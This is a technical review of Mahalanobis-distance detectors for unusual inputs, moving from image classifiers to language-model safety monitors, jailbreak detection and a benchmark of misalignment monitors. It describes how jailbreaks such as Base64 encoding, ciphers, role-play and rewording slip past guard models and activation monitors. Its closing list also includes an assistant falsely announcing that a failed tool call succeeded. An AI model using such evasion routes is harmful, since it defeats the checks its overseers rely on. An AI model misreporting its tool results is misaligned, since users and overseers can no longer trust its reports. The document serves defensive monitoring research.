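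A network's last layer computes logits of this same linear form. The log density of each class also contains the term −½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f, but this term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the term, so it can show that an input is far from every class, which output confidence cannot do reliably.

Many distributions other than the Gaussian lead to the same softmax form, because any factor common to all classes cancels in the same way. A network can therefore classify well even when its activations are far from Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claim only that the activations might be Gaussian. In support, they show that assigning each image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as using the softmax.

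They add two refinements. One changes every pixel of the new image slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which in their experiments separated familiar from unusual images more clearly. The other computes a score at every layer and takes a weighted sum. They tested each version on a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the unusual inputs. The control limit allowed an alarm on 5% of familiar images:

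| Detector | House numbers detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 32% | 0.899 |
| ODIN (output confidence with rescaled logits and adjusted pixels) | 87% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 55% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis, with adjusted pixels | 92% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis, with all layers | 91% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis, with both refinements | 96% | 0.991 |

Without the refinements, the Mahalanobis distance detected far fewer house numbers than ODIN did, so the full method's lead over ODIN comes from the refinements. The layer weights come from a logistic regression fitted to validation images, which normally requires examples of what the detector should catch. Lee and colleagues report that the method performed as well when tuned on familiar images alone. Later studies mostly use only the activations just before the logits instead of combining layers.

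### Subtracting what all the classes share

House numbers are an easy test because they look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examines harder cases, in which the unusual images resemble the familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the unusual images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.75, while output confidence had 0.80.

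Ren and colleagues broke the distance down by direction. In the 120 directions where the familiar images varied most, the unusual images had clearly larger distances. The two groups had similar distances in the other directions, but those directions contributed a large part of the total and so diluted the difference, as in the earlier calculation with 100 and 1,000 variables.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training images, ignoring class. It subtracts the distance to this overall Gaussian from each class distance, and the smallest difference is the score. Suppose the two classes at −5 and 5 also have a second activation, independent of the first, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. A value of 3 there adds 9 to both the class distances and the overall distance, so the differences don't change. In the first activation, the overall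 variance is 26 because it includes the gap between the classes. A value of 0 there has a distance of 25 from either class and 0 from the overall mean, so its relative score remains 25.

The correction raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 in the CIFAR-100 test, about one point above output confidence, and from 0.53 to 0.69 in a test on DNA sequences. It helped less or not at all for most networks trained first on a very large dataset and then on the familiar images. For one such network on the CIFAR-100 test, AUROC was 0.944 with the plain distance and 0.931 with the relative distance.

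The subtraction can also remove evidence that an image is unfamiliar. In the two-activation example, a value of 20 in the second activation is 20 standard deviations from anything familiar, but it adds 400 to both distances and so doesn't change their difference. The relative score is therefore better suited to detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones than images that are strange in ways unrelated to class.

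*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the covariance matrix raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.69 to 0.80 across four tests with similar-looking images.

### Similar accuracy, different detection

The same score can perform very differently on networks with similar accuracy. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with accuracies of 87.1% and 84.5%. They set each control limit so that 5% of familiar images raised an alarm, then tested images from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. The detector missed 58.2% of the NINCO images on the more accurate network and 31.3% on the less accurate one.

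Müller and Hein call these figures false positive rates because they count an image as "positive" when the detector accepts it as familiar. For an operator, they are miss rates. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of images would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

A main cause was that the activation vectors in the more accurate network varied widely in length (the square root of the sum of the squared activations), both between classes and within them. If the 1,024 activations were normally distributed with a shared covariance matrix, the lengths would stay close to their expected value. The shared matrix also fitted many classes badly.

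Using one shared variance for all classes can give a familiar image a higher Mahalanobis score than an unusual one. Suppose there is one activation and two equally common classes, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. An unusual image 4 standard deviations from the mean of the narrow class is 4 units away and scores 16/5, or 3.2. A familiar image 2 standard deviations from the mean of the wide class is 6 units away and scores 36/5, or 7.2. Any threshold that flags the unusual image also flags the familiar one.

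In the network with the 58.2% miss rate, images with short activation vectors received low scores whether they were familiar or not, and many of the unusual images had short vectors. When Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of unusual images, detection improved, and when they shortened them, it got worse. This also explains why the Mahalanobis distance sometimes fails to flag plain black or single-colour images, which produce small activations throughout the network.

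The proposed fix is to divide every activation vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance or computing scores. This reduced the more accurate network's miss rate from 58.2% to 31.3%, which was coincidentally the other network's miss rate without the fix. The other network's vectors already had lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts, and normalising made its detection slightly worse on average. Of 44 networks, only three did worse with normalisation.

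Müller and Hein compared these scores with many rivals. The table gives results for the more accurate network on NINCO, and averages over all 44 networks and five sets of unusual images:

| Detector | NINCO images missed | Average miss rate, 44 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 48.2% | 52.7% |
| Energy | 38.3% | 53.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| ViM | 50.4% | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 42.5% |
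| Relative Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 31.3% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.4% | 38.9% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance was the worst of these detectors on one network, but on average it performed better than output confidence, energy and nearest neighbours. The normalised version had the lowest miss rate on 30 of the 44 networks, though it still missed about a third of unusual images on average. On the hardest of the five sets for the 87.1% network, it missed 62% of unusual images, while energy missed 48%.

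Variation between networks probably matters more to an operator than the averages do. On one ResNet-50 (a widely used image network), the plain Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5% of unusual images, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Normalising reduced this to 44.5%. Good published results for the distance on one network are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

### Predicting performance from the reference data

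Accuracy is a poor guide for predicting, before deployment, whether the Mahalanobis distance will work on a given network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) found that networks more than ten percentage points more accurate than others did not necessarily detect unusual images better. Two properties of the networks' activations on familiar images were more informative.

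Local intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. If doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 8, the local dimension is 3, because 2³ = 8. Janiak and colleagues estimated it from each point's distances to its 50 nearest neighbours.

The within-class spectral slope describes how fast the variance falls from the widest direction within classes to the narrowest. It is calculated by listing the variances of the within-class covariance matrix in descending order, taking their logarithms and fitting a straight line. Networks with a lower product of this line's steepness and the local dimension tended to have better detection with the plain distance, the relative distance and the distance from a single overall mean.

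They used the same product to adjust the activations. Their method divides each vector by its length raised to a power β, which it chooses for each network using only familiar images. Setting β = 0 changes nothing, and β = 1 gives the normalisation that Müller and Hein proposed. On average over 12 networks and five sets of unusual images, the false positive rate at the usual 95% setting was 37.2% for the plain distance, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen β. The rate was 40.1% for nearest neighbours and 52.7% for output confidence.

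The gain from choosing β was therefore small. The method looks for the clearest turning point in the product as β varies. This is often a maximum, although across networks low products went with good detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between networks need not determine the best β within one. The product may be a useful indicator, but they have not shown that lowering it improves detection.

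Their results are also evidence against any fixed rule about which directions to keep. They recalculated the distance using only the widest or only the narrowest directions. For one network, most of the useful information was in the narrow directions, whereas Ren and colleagues had found it in the wide ones.

### Directions lost in training

Adjusting the score cannot help if the activations do not contain the relevant difference, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats from Li and colleagues. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that models can be expected to lose such differences when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs.

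Features that all those images share carry no information about the class, so training does not push the network to represent them. The usual penalty on large weights even favours dropping them.

Yang and colleagues analyse a linear model with input x = y a + s, where y is the class (1 or −1), a is a fixed direction and s is variation unrelated to the class. The best penalised solution needs to respond only to changes along a. If an unusual image differs from a familiar one only in directions at right angles to a, both have the same activations and therefore the same score.

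A real network may keep some trace of the difference, and the Mahalanobis distance could magnify it, since the distance gives most weight to directions with little variance. Yang and colleagues argue that shrinkage limits this magnification. If shrinkage adds λ to the variance in every direction, a difference of length d in the suppressed directions adds at most d²/λ to the score. With λ = 0.01 and d = 0.05, that is only 0.25.

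They tested the argument on eight single-domain datasets, including tissue, satellite and food images. They set the limit to catch 95% of unusual images and measured how many familiar images raised an alarm, so here the false positive rate has its ordinary meaning. The table gives the averages for a ResNet-50:

| Detector | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
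| Output confidence | 51% | 73% |
| Energy | 53% | 74% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35% | 70% |
| ViM | 26% | 70% |
| Mahalanobis | 26% | 70% |

An operator of a tissue classifier who wanted to catch 95% of non-tissue images would therefore get false alarms on a quarter of normal slides. Catching 95% of images of new tissue types would raise that to more than two thirds.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using DINOv2, a network trained on varied images without class labels. Its false positive rate was 1% for other domains but 81% for new classes in the same domain. They then trained the ResNet-50 to predict both the class and the part of DINOv2's activations that does not depend on class. This lowered the false positive rate of the ResNet-50's Mahalanobis distance from 26% to 14% for other domains and from 70% to 59% for new classes.

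These improvements support the claim that both training and the scoring formula matter. However, the directions that help distinguish unfamiliar images were probably weakened rather than completely lost. In nearly all the experiments, images from other domains still had larger components outside the class directions than familiar images did. The Mahalanobis distance also had the lowest false positive rate of the eight detectors tested on those images, which would be surprising if there were no differences left in those directions for it to magnify.

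### When the classifier's errors are the target

All the comparisons above test how well detectors flag unusual images. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines that task so that flagging a familiar image counts as a detector error even when the classifier has mislabelled the image.

The ranking changes when researchers test how well the detectors find the classifier's errors rather than unusual inputs. Output confidence then usually does better than the Mahalanobis distance, except where unusual inputs cause most of the errors. A score from the last layer becomes available at the same time as the label, so it cannot warn of an error before the classifier makes it, but it can still keep someone from acting on a wrong label.

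Anthony and Kamnitsas measured both tasks on the same medical images. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, and then used images with rulers or annotations as the unusual inputs. The table shows AUROC for detecting these inputs and for detecting wrong diagnoses, averaged over five training runs:

| Images and network | Unusual images: confidence | Unusual images: Mahalanobis | Errors: confidence | Errors: Mahalanobis |
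|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of unusual images in all four comparisons, but it was outperformed in all four comparisons on detecting errors. On the ultrasound images, it detected errors little better than chance. Output confidence also did poorly, and an ensemble hardly improved on it.

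Anthony and Kamnitsas explain the reversal by showing that a ruler can raise a network's confidence, for example when the ruler resembles a pattern that the training images linked to a diagnosis. Confidence scores then fail to detect the ruler. Mahalanobis distance detects it more often, but the network may still diagnose the image correctly.

The researchers also edited the ruler or annotation out of each of the 478 unusual images and ran the networks again. Some diagnoses had been correct only because of the ruler or annotation, and filtering by confidence increased the share of such diagnoses among the unusual images it accepted. The error results therefore cannot be taken entirely at face value, since they count these diagnoses as successes even though they could easily become failures at a hospital that uses rulers differently.

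A larger comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, covers more kinds of error. For each detector it calculates the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible control limits. Lower figures are better. These are some of the results for vision transformers, a type of image network on which the Mahalanobis distance had previously done well:

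| Test images | Output confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Wildlife cameras, ordinary test images | 8.6% | 18.8% |

Output confidence did better than the Mahalanobis distance on all six ordinary test sets in the study, and on every test with corrupted images or unfamiliar varieties. The Mahalanobis distance did better on most of the tests with entirely new classes. In those tests the researchers left out errors on familiar images, so detecting errors was the same task as detecting unusual images.

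The study also found that rounding can make output confidence worse at detecting errors. Modern classifiers are often so confident that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many probabilities to exactly 1, and a detector cannot rank images that share the same score. Using 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting a vision transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95. Rounding may therefore partly explain why other detectors outperformed output confidence in some earlier comparisons.

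*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that none of the nine confidence scores it tested on six medical datasets consistently beat the softmax probability. It concludes that a score that is better at detecting unusual images is not necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar ones.

The most favourable medical result for the Mahalanobis distance comes from segmentation, where a network outlines a structure in an image instead of naming a class. Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, studied a network that marks lung damage on CT scans. Such networks can fail silently on scans unlike their training data, producing a wrong outline with no sign of error. Gonzalez and colleagues computed the distance from the trained network's activations and report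 that it effectively detected scans the network segmented incorrectly. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) proposes the same kind of detector to warn that a model is unsuitable for a particular patient.

This fits the pattern in the classification studies. The failures occur on scans that differ from the training data, so a detector of unusual scans has a good chance of catching them. It would probably be worse at catching mistakes on scans from a familiar hospital and scanner.

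Anthony and Kamnitsas also filtered their skin and ultrasound images with both scores, first removing images with a large Mahalanobis distance and then those with low output confidence. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate, and rulers and annotations influenced fewer of them. However, the two filters together discarded more images than either did alone, and somebody has to examine the discarded images by other means.

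## Text experiments on harmful and harmless inputs

Most of the image experiments test whether a score detects unusual inputs, while text experiments often test more directly for harm. Researchers use harmless texts as the reference data and measure whether toxic comments, hate speech, spam or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) score higher than other harmless texts. The labels describe the text rather than the model's response, and a model may reply sensibly to a hateful message. These experiments therefore show how well a score detects harmful inputs, which is not quite the same as how well it predicts failures.

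Researchers report AUROCs above 0.95 for two detectors fitted only to harmless text, but in the study with the most careful controls, toxic and hateful texts scored slightly lower than harmless ones. The choice of harmless texts probably explains much of the difference between these results.

### A distance from harmless text

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reduces each text to nine numbers that describe how a language model's activations change from layer to layer. The main model is Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 600 million parameters.

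Four of the numbers describe how much the activation vectors turn between one layer and the next, measured by the cosine of the angle between them (1 means no turn). They are the average cosine, the smallest cosine, the amount of turning in the last third of the layers, and the ratio of that amount to the turning in the first third. A fifth is the cosine about a sixth of the way through the network. Two more describe how the differences between the tokens' activations grow or shrink with depth. The last two compare the outputs of each layer's attention, which moves information between tokens, and its feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. One measures whether the two outputs point the same way, and the other measures how attention's share of their combined size changes with depth.

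The deviation score is the Mahalanobis distance of these nine numbers from those of 200 to 250 harmless texts, with very light shrinkage. With more than 20 reference texts per number, the covariance estimate should be fairly stable. Saghir used labelled examples to choose the nine numbers from 21 candidates, keeping the set that best separated harmful from harmless texts in either direction. The final score uses no labels, and a larger distance always counts as more suspicious.

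### Matching the lengths

Harmful and harmless texts often differ in length. In Saghir's data, jailbreaks had on average 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary prompts, and spam messages had 2.3 times as many as other text messages. A score based only on token count would therefore appear to detect jailbreaks and spam.

To remove this advantage, Saghir sorted the texts into ten bins by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts from each bin, leaving out bins that contained only one kind. The table compares AUROC before and after matching for the distance and for a rival score, Input-D²H:

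| Harmful texts | Input-D²H, all lengths | Input-D²H, matched | Distance, all lengths | Distance, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Toxic chat messages | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Hate speech | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |

Input-D²H measures how widely the tokens' activations spread within a layer and how far they move between layers. Saghir adapted it from a method for checking generated answers, so its poor results here are weak evidence about the original method. On spam, its detection performance fell from excellent to barely better than chance.

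Matching texts by length does not always lower a score's AUROC. On spam, the AUROC of another rival score rose from 0.528 to 0.805 after matching. Matching also changes which texts are tested, since only 30% of the spam data remained, and the matched figures apply only to lengths that both groups share. An operator whose harmful traffic really is longer could use length as a signal, but measuring it does not require activations.

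### Harmful texts that score lower

In the bottom two rows of the table, the distance ranks toxic and hateful texts below harmless ones whether or not the texts are matched for length, so length does not explain the result. Saghir repeated the test on held-out texts and also trained a linear classifier on the same nine numbers, using labelled examples. On hate speech, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.644 and the distance 0.444. On toxic chat messages, the classifier had 0.656 and the distance 0.457, although the 0.457 could be due to chance. The nine numbers therefore contain some information about harm, but the distance tends to rank harmful texts slightly below harmless ones.

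Another test used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. Saghir fixed the features, the direction of the score and the sample sizes before computing anything on the test data. The distance had an AUROC of 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.448 to 0.487. An earlier, smaller test on the same collection gave 0.478 and was inconclusive.

Reversing the score would raise the hate speech figure only to 0.556 and would ruin detection of spam and jailbreaks. An operator would also need labelled examples to know when to reverse it, and with labelled examples a classifier is the better choice.

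### Centre and spread

The reversal is surprising because, in every dataset, the centre of the harmful group was farther from the reference mean than the centre of the harmless group. But the score measures the distance of each text, and those distances depend on the group's spread as well as its centre.

Take one variable, with reference mean μ, and a group of texts with mean ν. The deviation of any text x in the group splits into two parts:

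x − μ = (x − ν) + (ν − μ).

Squaring gives (x − ν)² + 2(x − ν)(ν − μ) + (ν − μ)². Averaging over the group removes the middle term, because x − ν averages zero. What remains is

average of (x − μ)² = (ν − μ)² + variance of the group.

The same steps work for several variables and give

average D² = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹ C),

where Σ is the reference covariance, C is the covariance of the group, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term is the displacement of the group's centre and the second is its spread, both in units set by the reference data. The identity holds for any distribution.

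Suppose four harmless texts have the values −4, −2, 2 and 4, two harmful texts have the values 1 and 3, and the score is the square of the value. The harmless group has displacement 0 and spread 10, so its average score is 10. The harmful group has displacement 2² = 4 and spread 1, so its average score is 5. The harmful text at 1 scores higher than none of the harmless texts and the one at 3 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 2/8, or 0.25. Squaring removes the sign of each value, so the score can't reflect that both harmful texts lie above the reference mean. A classifier that ranked the texts by value would place the harmful text higher in five of the eight pairs, for an AUROC of 0.63.

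With many variables, a small drop in variance can cancel the effect of a large shift on the average score. In the earlier calculation, a shift of 4 standard deviations among 100 variables raised the average score from 100 to 116, assuming the spread stayed the same. If the shifted cases had 20% less variance in every direction, the spread would contribute 80 instead of 100, and the average score would be 96, below that of normal cases.

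Saghir tested the explanation by moving the harmful points towards or away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread. The centres and the harmless points stayed where they were. The table shows how the harmful group differed from the harmless one on held-out texts, and the AUROC before and after the change:

| Harmful texts | Difference in displacement | Difference in spread | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
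|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Civil Comments | +0.18 | −0.53 | 0.467 | 0.488 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

Equalizing the spread removed the reversal on toxic messages and hate speech, which supports the explanation. It worsened spam detection, because spam was more spread out than ordinary messages and that difference had been helping the score. The changes for jailbreaks and Civil Comments were small enough to be due to chance.

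On Civil Comments, the harmful texts had the higher average squared distance, yet the AUROC stayed below 0.5. The small example gives a similar result. Giving its harmful group a spread of 10 moves the values 1 and 3 to about −1.2 and 5.2. The average harmful score is then 14, against 10 for harmless texts, but the AUROC is exactly 0.5 because one harmful text scores higher than every harmless text and the other scores higher than none.

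The experiment moves points rather than texts, and some of the moved points may not correspond to any possible text. It also needs labels, so an operator could not use it to repair a score. Saghir did not find out why toxic texts cluster more tightly. An operator who has harmful examples can avoid the problem by modelling the harmful group too. *TrajGuard* (2026), a monitor that follows a model's activations as the model writes, fits one Gaussian to harmless activations and another to malicious ones, but this loses the advantage of not needing harmful examples.

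### How general the reversal is

Saghir is an independent researcher working alone, and the models tested have between 360 million and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5 in 19 of 20 cases across five of these models and four datasets. This agreement shows that the result does not depend on one model, but because the models were all tested on the same texts, it does not show that the result will recur on others.

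In ten earlier evaluations, the distance ranked the unusual or harmful texts significantly higher in five and gave inconclusive results in the other five, with no further significant reversals. The positive results for jailbreaks are limited because the ordinary prompts and the jailbreaks came from different collections, and only 18 of each remained in the held-out test after matching. The reversal is best regarded as a possible outcome of using a distance score that operators have to check for, rather than the usual one.

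Other OOD detectors were no more dependable. Saghir compared several on length-matched texts:

| Harmful texts | Energy | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | 0.607 | 0.591 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| Hate speech | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Spam | 0.338 | 0.298 | 0.925 | 0.867 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text, and the nearest-neighbour score uses ordinary activations from the last layer. No detector exceeded 0.5 on all four datasets. On toxic messages, the nearest-neighbour score was even more reversed than the distance, so the nine unusual features cannot be the only cause of the reversal. Energy and perplexity ranked spam below ordinary messages, perhaps because advertising copy is very predictable.

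### An angle from a reference direction

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports much better results with an even simpler score. The method, LatentBiopsy, records the model's activations at the last token of each of 200 harmless instructions. It finds the direction in which these activations vary most, then measures the angle θ between that direction and the activations for a new prompt. The score depends on how improbable θ is under a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, fitted to the harmless angles. This amounts to ((θ − μ)/σ)², the squared Mahalanobis distance for one variable.

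The tests covered two small families of Qwen models, each in three versions: before safety training, after it, and with the ability to refuse removed. The distance score separated 520 harmful prompts from 520 harmless instructions with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964. Removing the ability to refuse hardly changed the result, so the score does not seem to depend on whether the model refuses. The score also perfectly separated the harmful prompts from 250 harmless prompts with aggressive wording.

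The harmful prompts again formed an extremely tight group, but its centre was far enough from the harmless mean to make it easy to detect. In one model, harmless prompts had a mean angle of 1.18 radians with a standard deviation of 0.27, and harmful prompts had a mean of 1.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average harmful score is the sum of a displacement term of (0.62/0.27)², or about 5.3, and a spread term of about 0.01, which makes it more than five times the harmless average of 1. In the other model family, harmful prompts had smaller angles than harmless ones, so an upper limit alone would have missed them.

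There are good reasons to doubt that the score responds to harm. All the harmful prompts came from one collection, AdvBench, and all the harmless instructions from another. Llorente-Saguer suggests that AdvBench prompts may follow such a narrow template that their last tokens produce nearly identical activations. If so, the score detects the template, and a harmful request in different words might go undetected. The experiment also did not match prompts by length. The score uses the layer that worked best on the evaluation prompts, but this matters less because every layer had an AUROC above 0.88.

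Even on these prompts, the reported precision at 90% recall implies that 7% to 13% of the harmless instructions would raise an alarm, which would be a high rate for a busy service.

### Modelling only safe text

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) propose T3, a larger system based on the same principle. They collected about 40,000 safe texts, mostly instructions and conversations with assistants, and converted each into vectors with three text-embedding models. T3 doesn't use the activations of the model it protects.

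T3 computes four nearest-neighbour features for each new text under each of three embedding models, giving twelve numbers per text. One feature records whether the text falls within the neighbourhood of any safe text, and another measures how many such neighbourhoods it falls within. The other two describe whether safe texts fall within the new text's own neighbourhood, whose size depends on the other texts in the test batch. T3 then uses only safe texts to model the usual values of these features, with either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe cases.

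The table gives AUROC for the second version, for the relative Mahalanobis distance applied to one set of embeddings, and for PolyGuard, a guard model trained on labelled examples:

| Harmful texts | T3 | Relative Mahalanobis | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 0.653 | 0.783 |
| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 0.556 | 0.790 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.358 | 0.867 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.482 | 0.790 |
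| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.485 | 0.860 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.357 | 0.807 |

T3 did very well on toxic comments and AdvBench but worse than the guard model on HarmBench and BeaverTails. The relative Mahalanobis distance ranked harmful prompts below safe ones on all four lower datasets, so backward rankings also occur with features other than Saghir's. The plain Mahalanobis distance did better in a separate illustration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance.

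The choice of harmless texts may help explain why the Civil Comments result differs so much from Saghir's 0.467. Saghir compared toxic comments with non-toxic comments from the same collection, while Ganguly and colleagues compared them with held-out instructions and conversations from their safe corpus. Online comments and instructions differ in subject, tone and length, and the main comparisons do not match texts by length. The test also included no polite comments, which might well have raised alarms too. The two studies used different features as well, so the harmless texts may not explain the whole gap.

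Two tests with harmful and harmless texts of the same kind gave opposite results. One used pairs of assistant responses in which people had chosen the better response. No method, including T3, did noticeably better than chance at separating the rejected responses from the chosen ones. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to toxic material in the chosen responses, and conclude that the reference data must actually be safe. The other test used OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts as well as harmless ones that models tend to refuse. After training on 3,500 of the harmless prompts, T3 had an AUROC of 0.934. So T3 can detect more than where a text came from, at least when the operator has safe examples that resemble the harmful ones.

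On four datasets, the two features that depend only on the safe neighbourhoods caught 95% of harmful texts at a false positive rate of 21% to 35%. The two that depend on the test batch reduced the rate to between 0.1% and 4%. Most of T3's accuracy therefore comes from features whose values depend on which other texts it scores at the same time. A benchmark supplies hundreds of similar harmful texts, while a real service may receive one among thousands of ordinary requests, so these results may not show how T3 would behave on ordinary traffic.

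### Learning from unusual inputs

A distance score may be more useful for finding new kinds of attack than for judging each prompt. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to find new attacks. The work began with a toll-road company's customer assistant and the worry that guard models recognise only familiar attacks. In a preliminary test, the guard model LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 12% of the same prompts encoded in Base64, which turns text into apparently random characters.

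AdaptiveGuard is a small language model trained to label prompts safe or unsafe, and these labels determine which prompts are blocked. It also computes the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the mean of each class and keeps the smaller distance, as in the image detector of Lee and colleagues. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances, the prompt counts as new and triggers an update to a small set of the model's weights.

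The test used ten kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers, role-play and translation into Zulu. The distance score flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%, which corresponds to false alarms on about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. It balanced precision and recall better than energy, a likelihood ratio or an ensemble did. AdaptiveGuard then needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack, while LlamaGuard needed four.

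The reference data behind these figures include both harmful and harmless prompts, and training also used 17,176 known jailbreaks to help separate familiar from unfamiliar prompts. The training prompts for these two classes were all shorter than 100 characters, while many attacks wrap the request in long instructions or code, so length may have made detection easier.

The updates used only actual jailbreak prompts. In operation, some alarms would come from harmless but unfamiliar prompts, such as the Icelandic message in the bank example. If the guard learned to treat every flagged prompt as unsafe, it would start refusing legitimate customers. Someone would have to label the flagged prompts first, though the distance would reduce the number to review.

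### Trained monitors under changed wording

The natural alternative to a distance score is a classifier trained on harmful and harmless examples. The classifier did better in Saghir's experiments, but its advantage was clear only on texts from the collections used to train it. On Civil Comments, which was not used in training, its AUROC was 0.555, with an interval that included 0.5, the chance level.

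Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) examine this weakness on a larger scale in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They reworded harmful and harmless requests, added persuasive arguments to them or wrapped them in jailbreak-style text. They then tested 38 activation-reading monitors on 15 language models from four developers. The monitors learn from labelled examples, so the study does not directly rank distance scores.

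For comparison, they trained a classifier on only the words and word pairs in each prompt, weighted by how distinctive they are. In all 15 models, it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably than Latent Guard, an established activation monitor, when Latent Guard read the activations at the end of the request. More flexible monitors that read the same activations did about as well as classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings. Access to the model's activations therefore gave no clear advantage over reading the text.

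Monitors did better when they used the activations from just before the model's first word. Mishra and colleagues compared these monitors with the simplest alarm, the model's own refusal. They set each monitor's limit so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. At that rate, the monitor caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%.

Part of this gain came from replies that refused in words the researchers' automatic check did not recognise. The monitor's score also rose and fell with the model's inclination to refuse. For prompts that one model refused and another answered, scores tended to be higher in the model that refused, whereas a score that reflected only the request would rank these prompts the same way in both models. Such a monitor can catch a prompt that the model nearly refused, but it is likely to miss one that the model is entirely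 willing to answer.

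## Experiments on misbehaving language models

The experiments in this section label the model's own behaviour, such as lying in reply to a harmless message, whereas those in the previous section mostly label the text that a model receives. The Mahalanobis distance helps a trained guard model somewhat and catches certain kinds of planted misbehaviour very well. But it misses nearly every example of some serious failures, and it can flag almost everything that a new group of harmless users writes.

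### Seven failures left out of training

Guard models are hard to test on unforeseen failures. Developers train them on huge collections of known failures, so a researcher would first have to discover a new kind. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training their own monitors on a narrow dataset. For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), they leave several well-known failures out of the training data and test the monitors on them.

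The guard's training data contain 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from a public collection of requests to an assistant. A language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model rated how harmful each response was. These ratings determined whether each conversation was labeled safe or unsafe.

The seven test sets each contain between 583 and 2,203 conversations:

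- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant complies with a disguised harmful request.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded. In one conversation a music service returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
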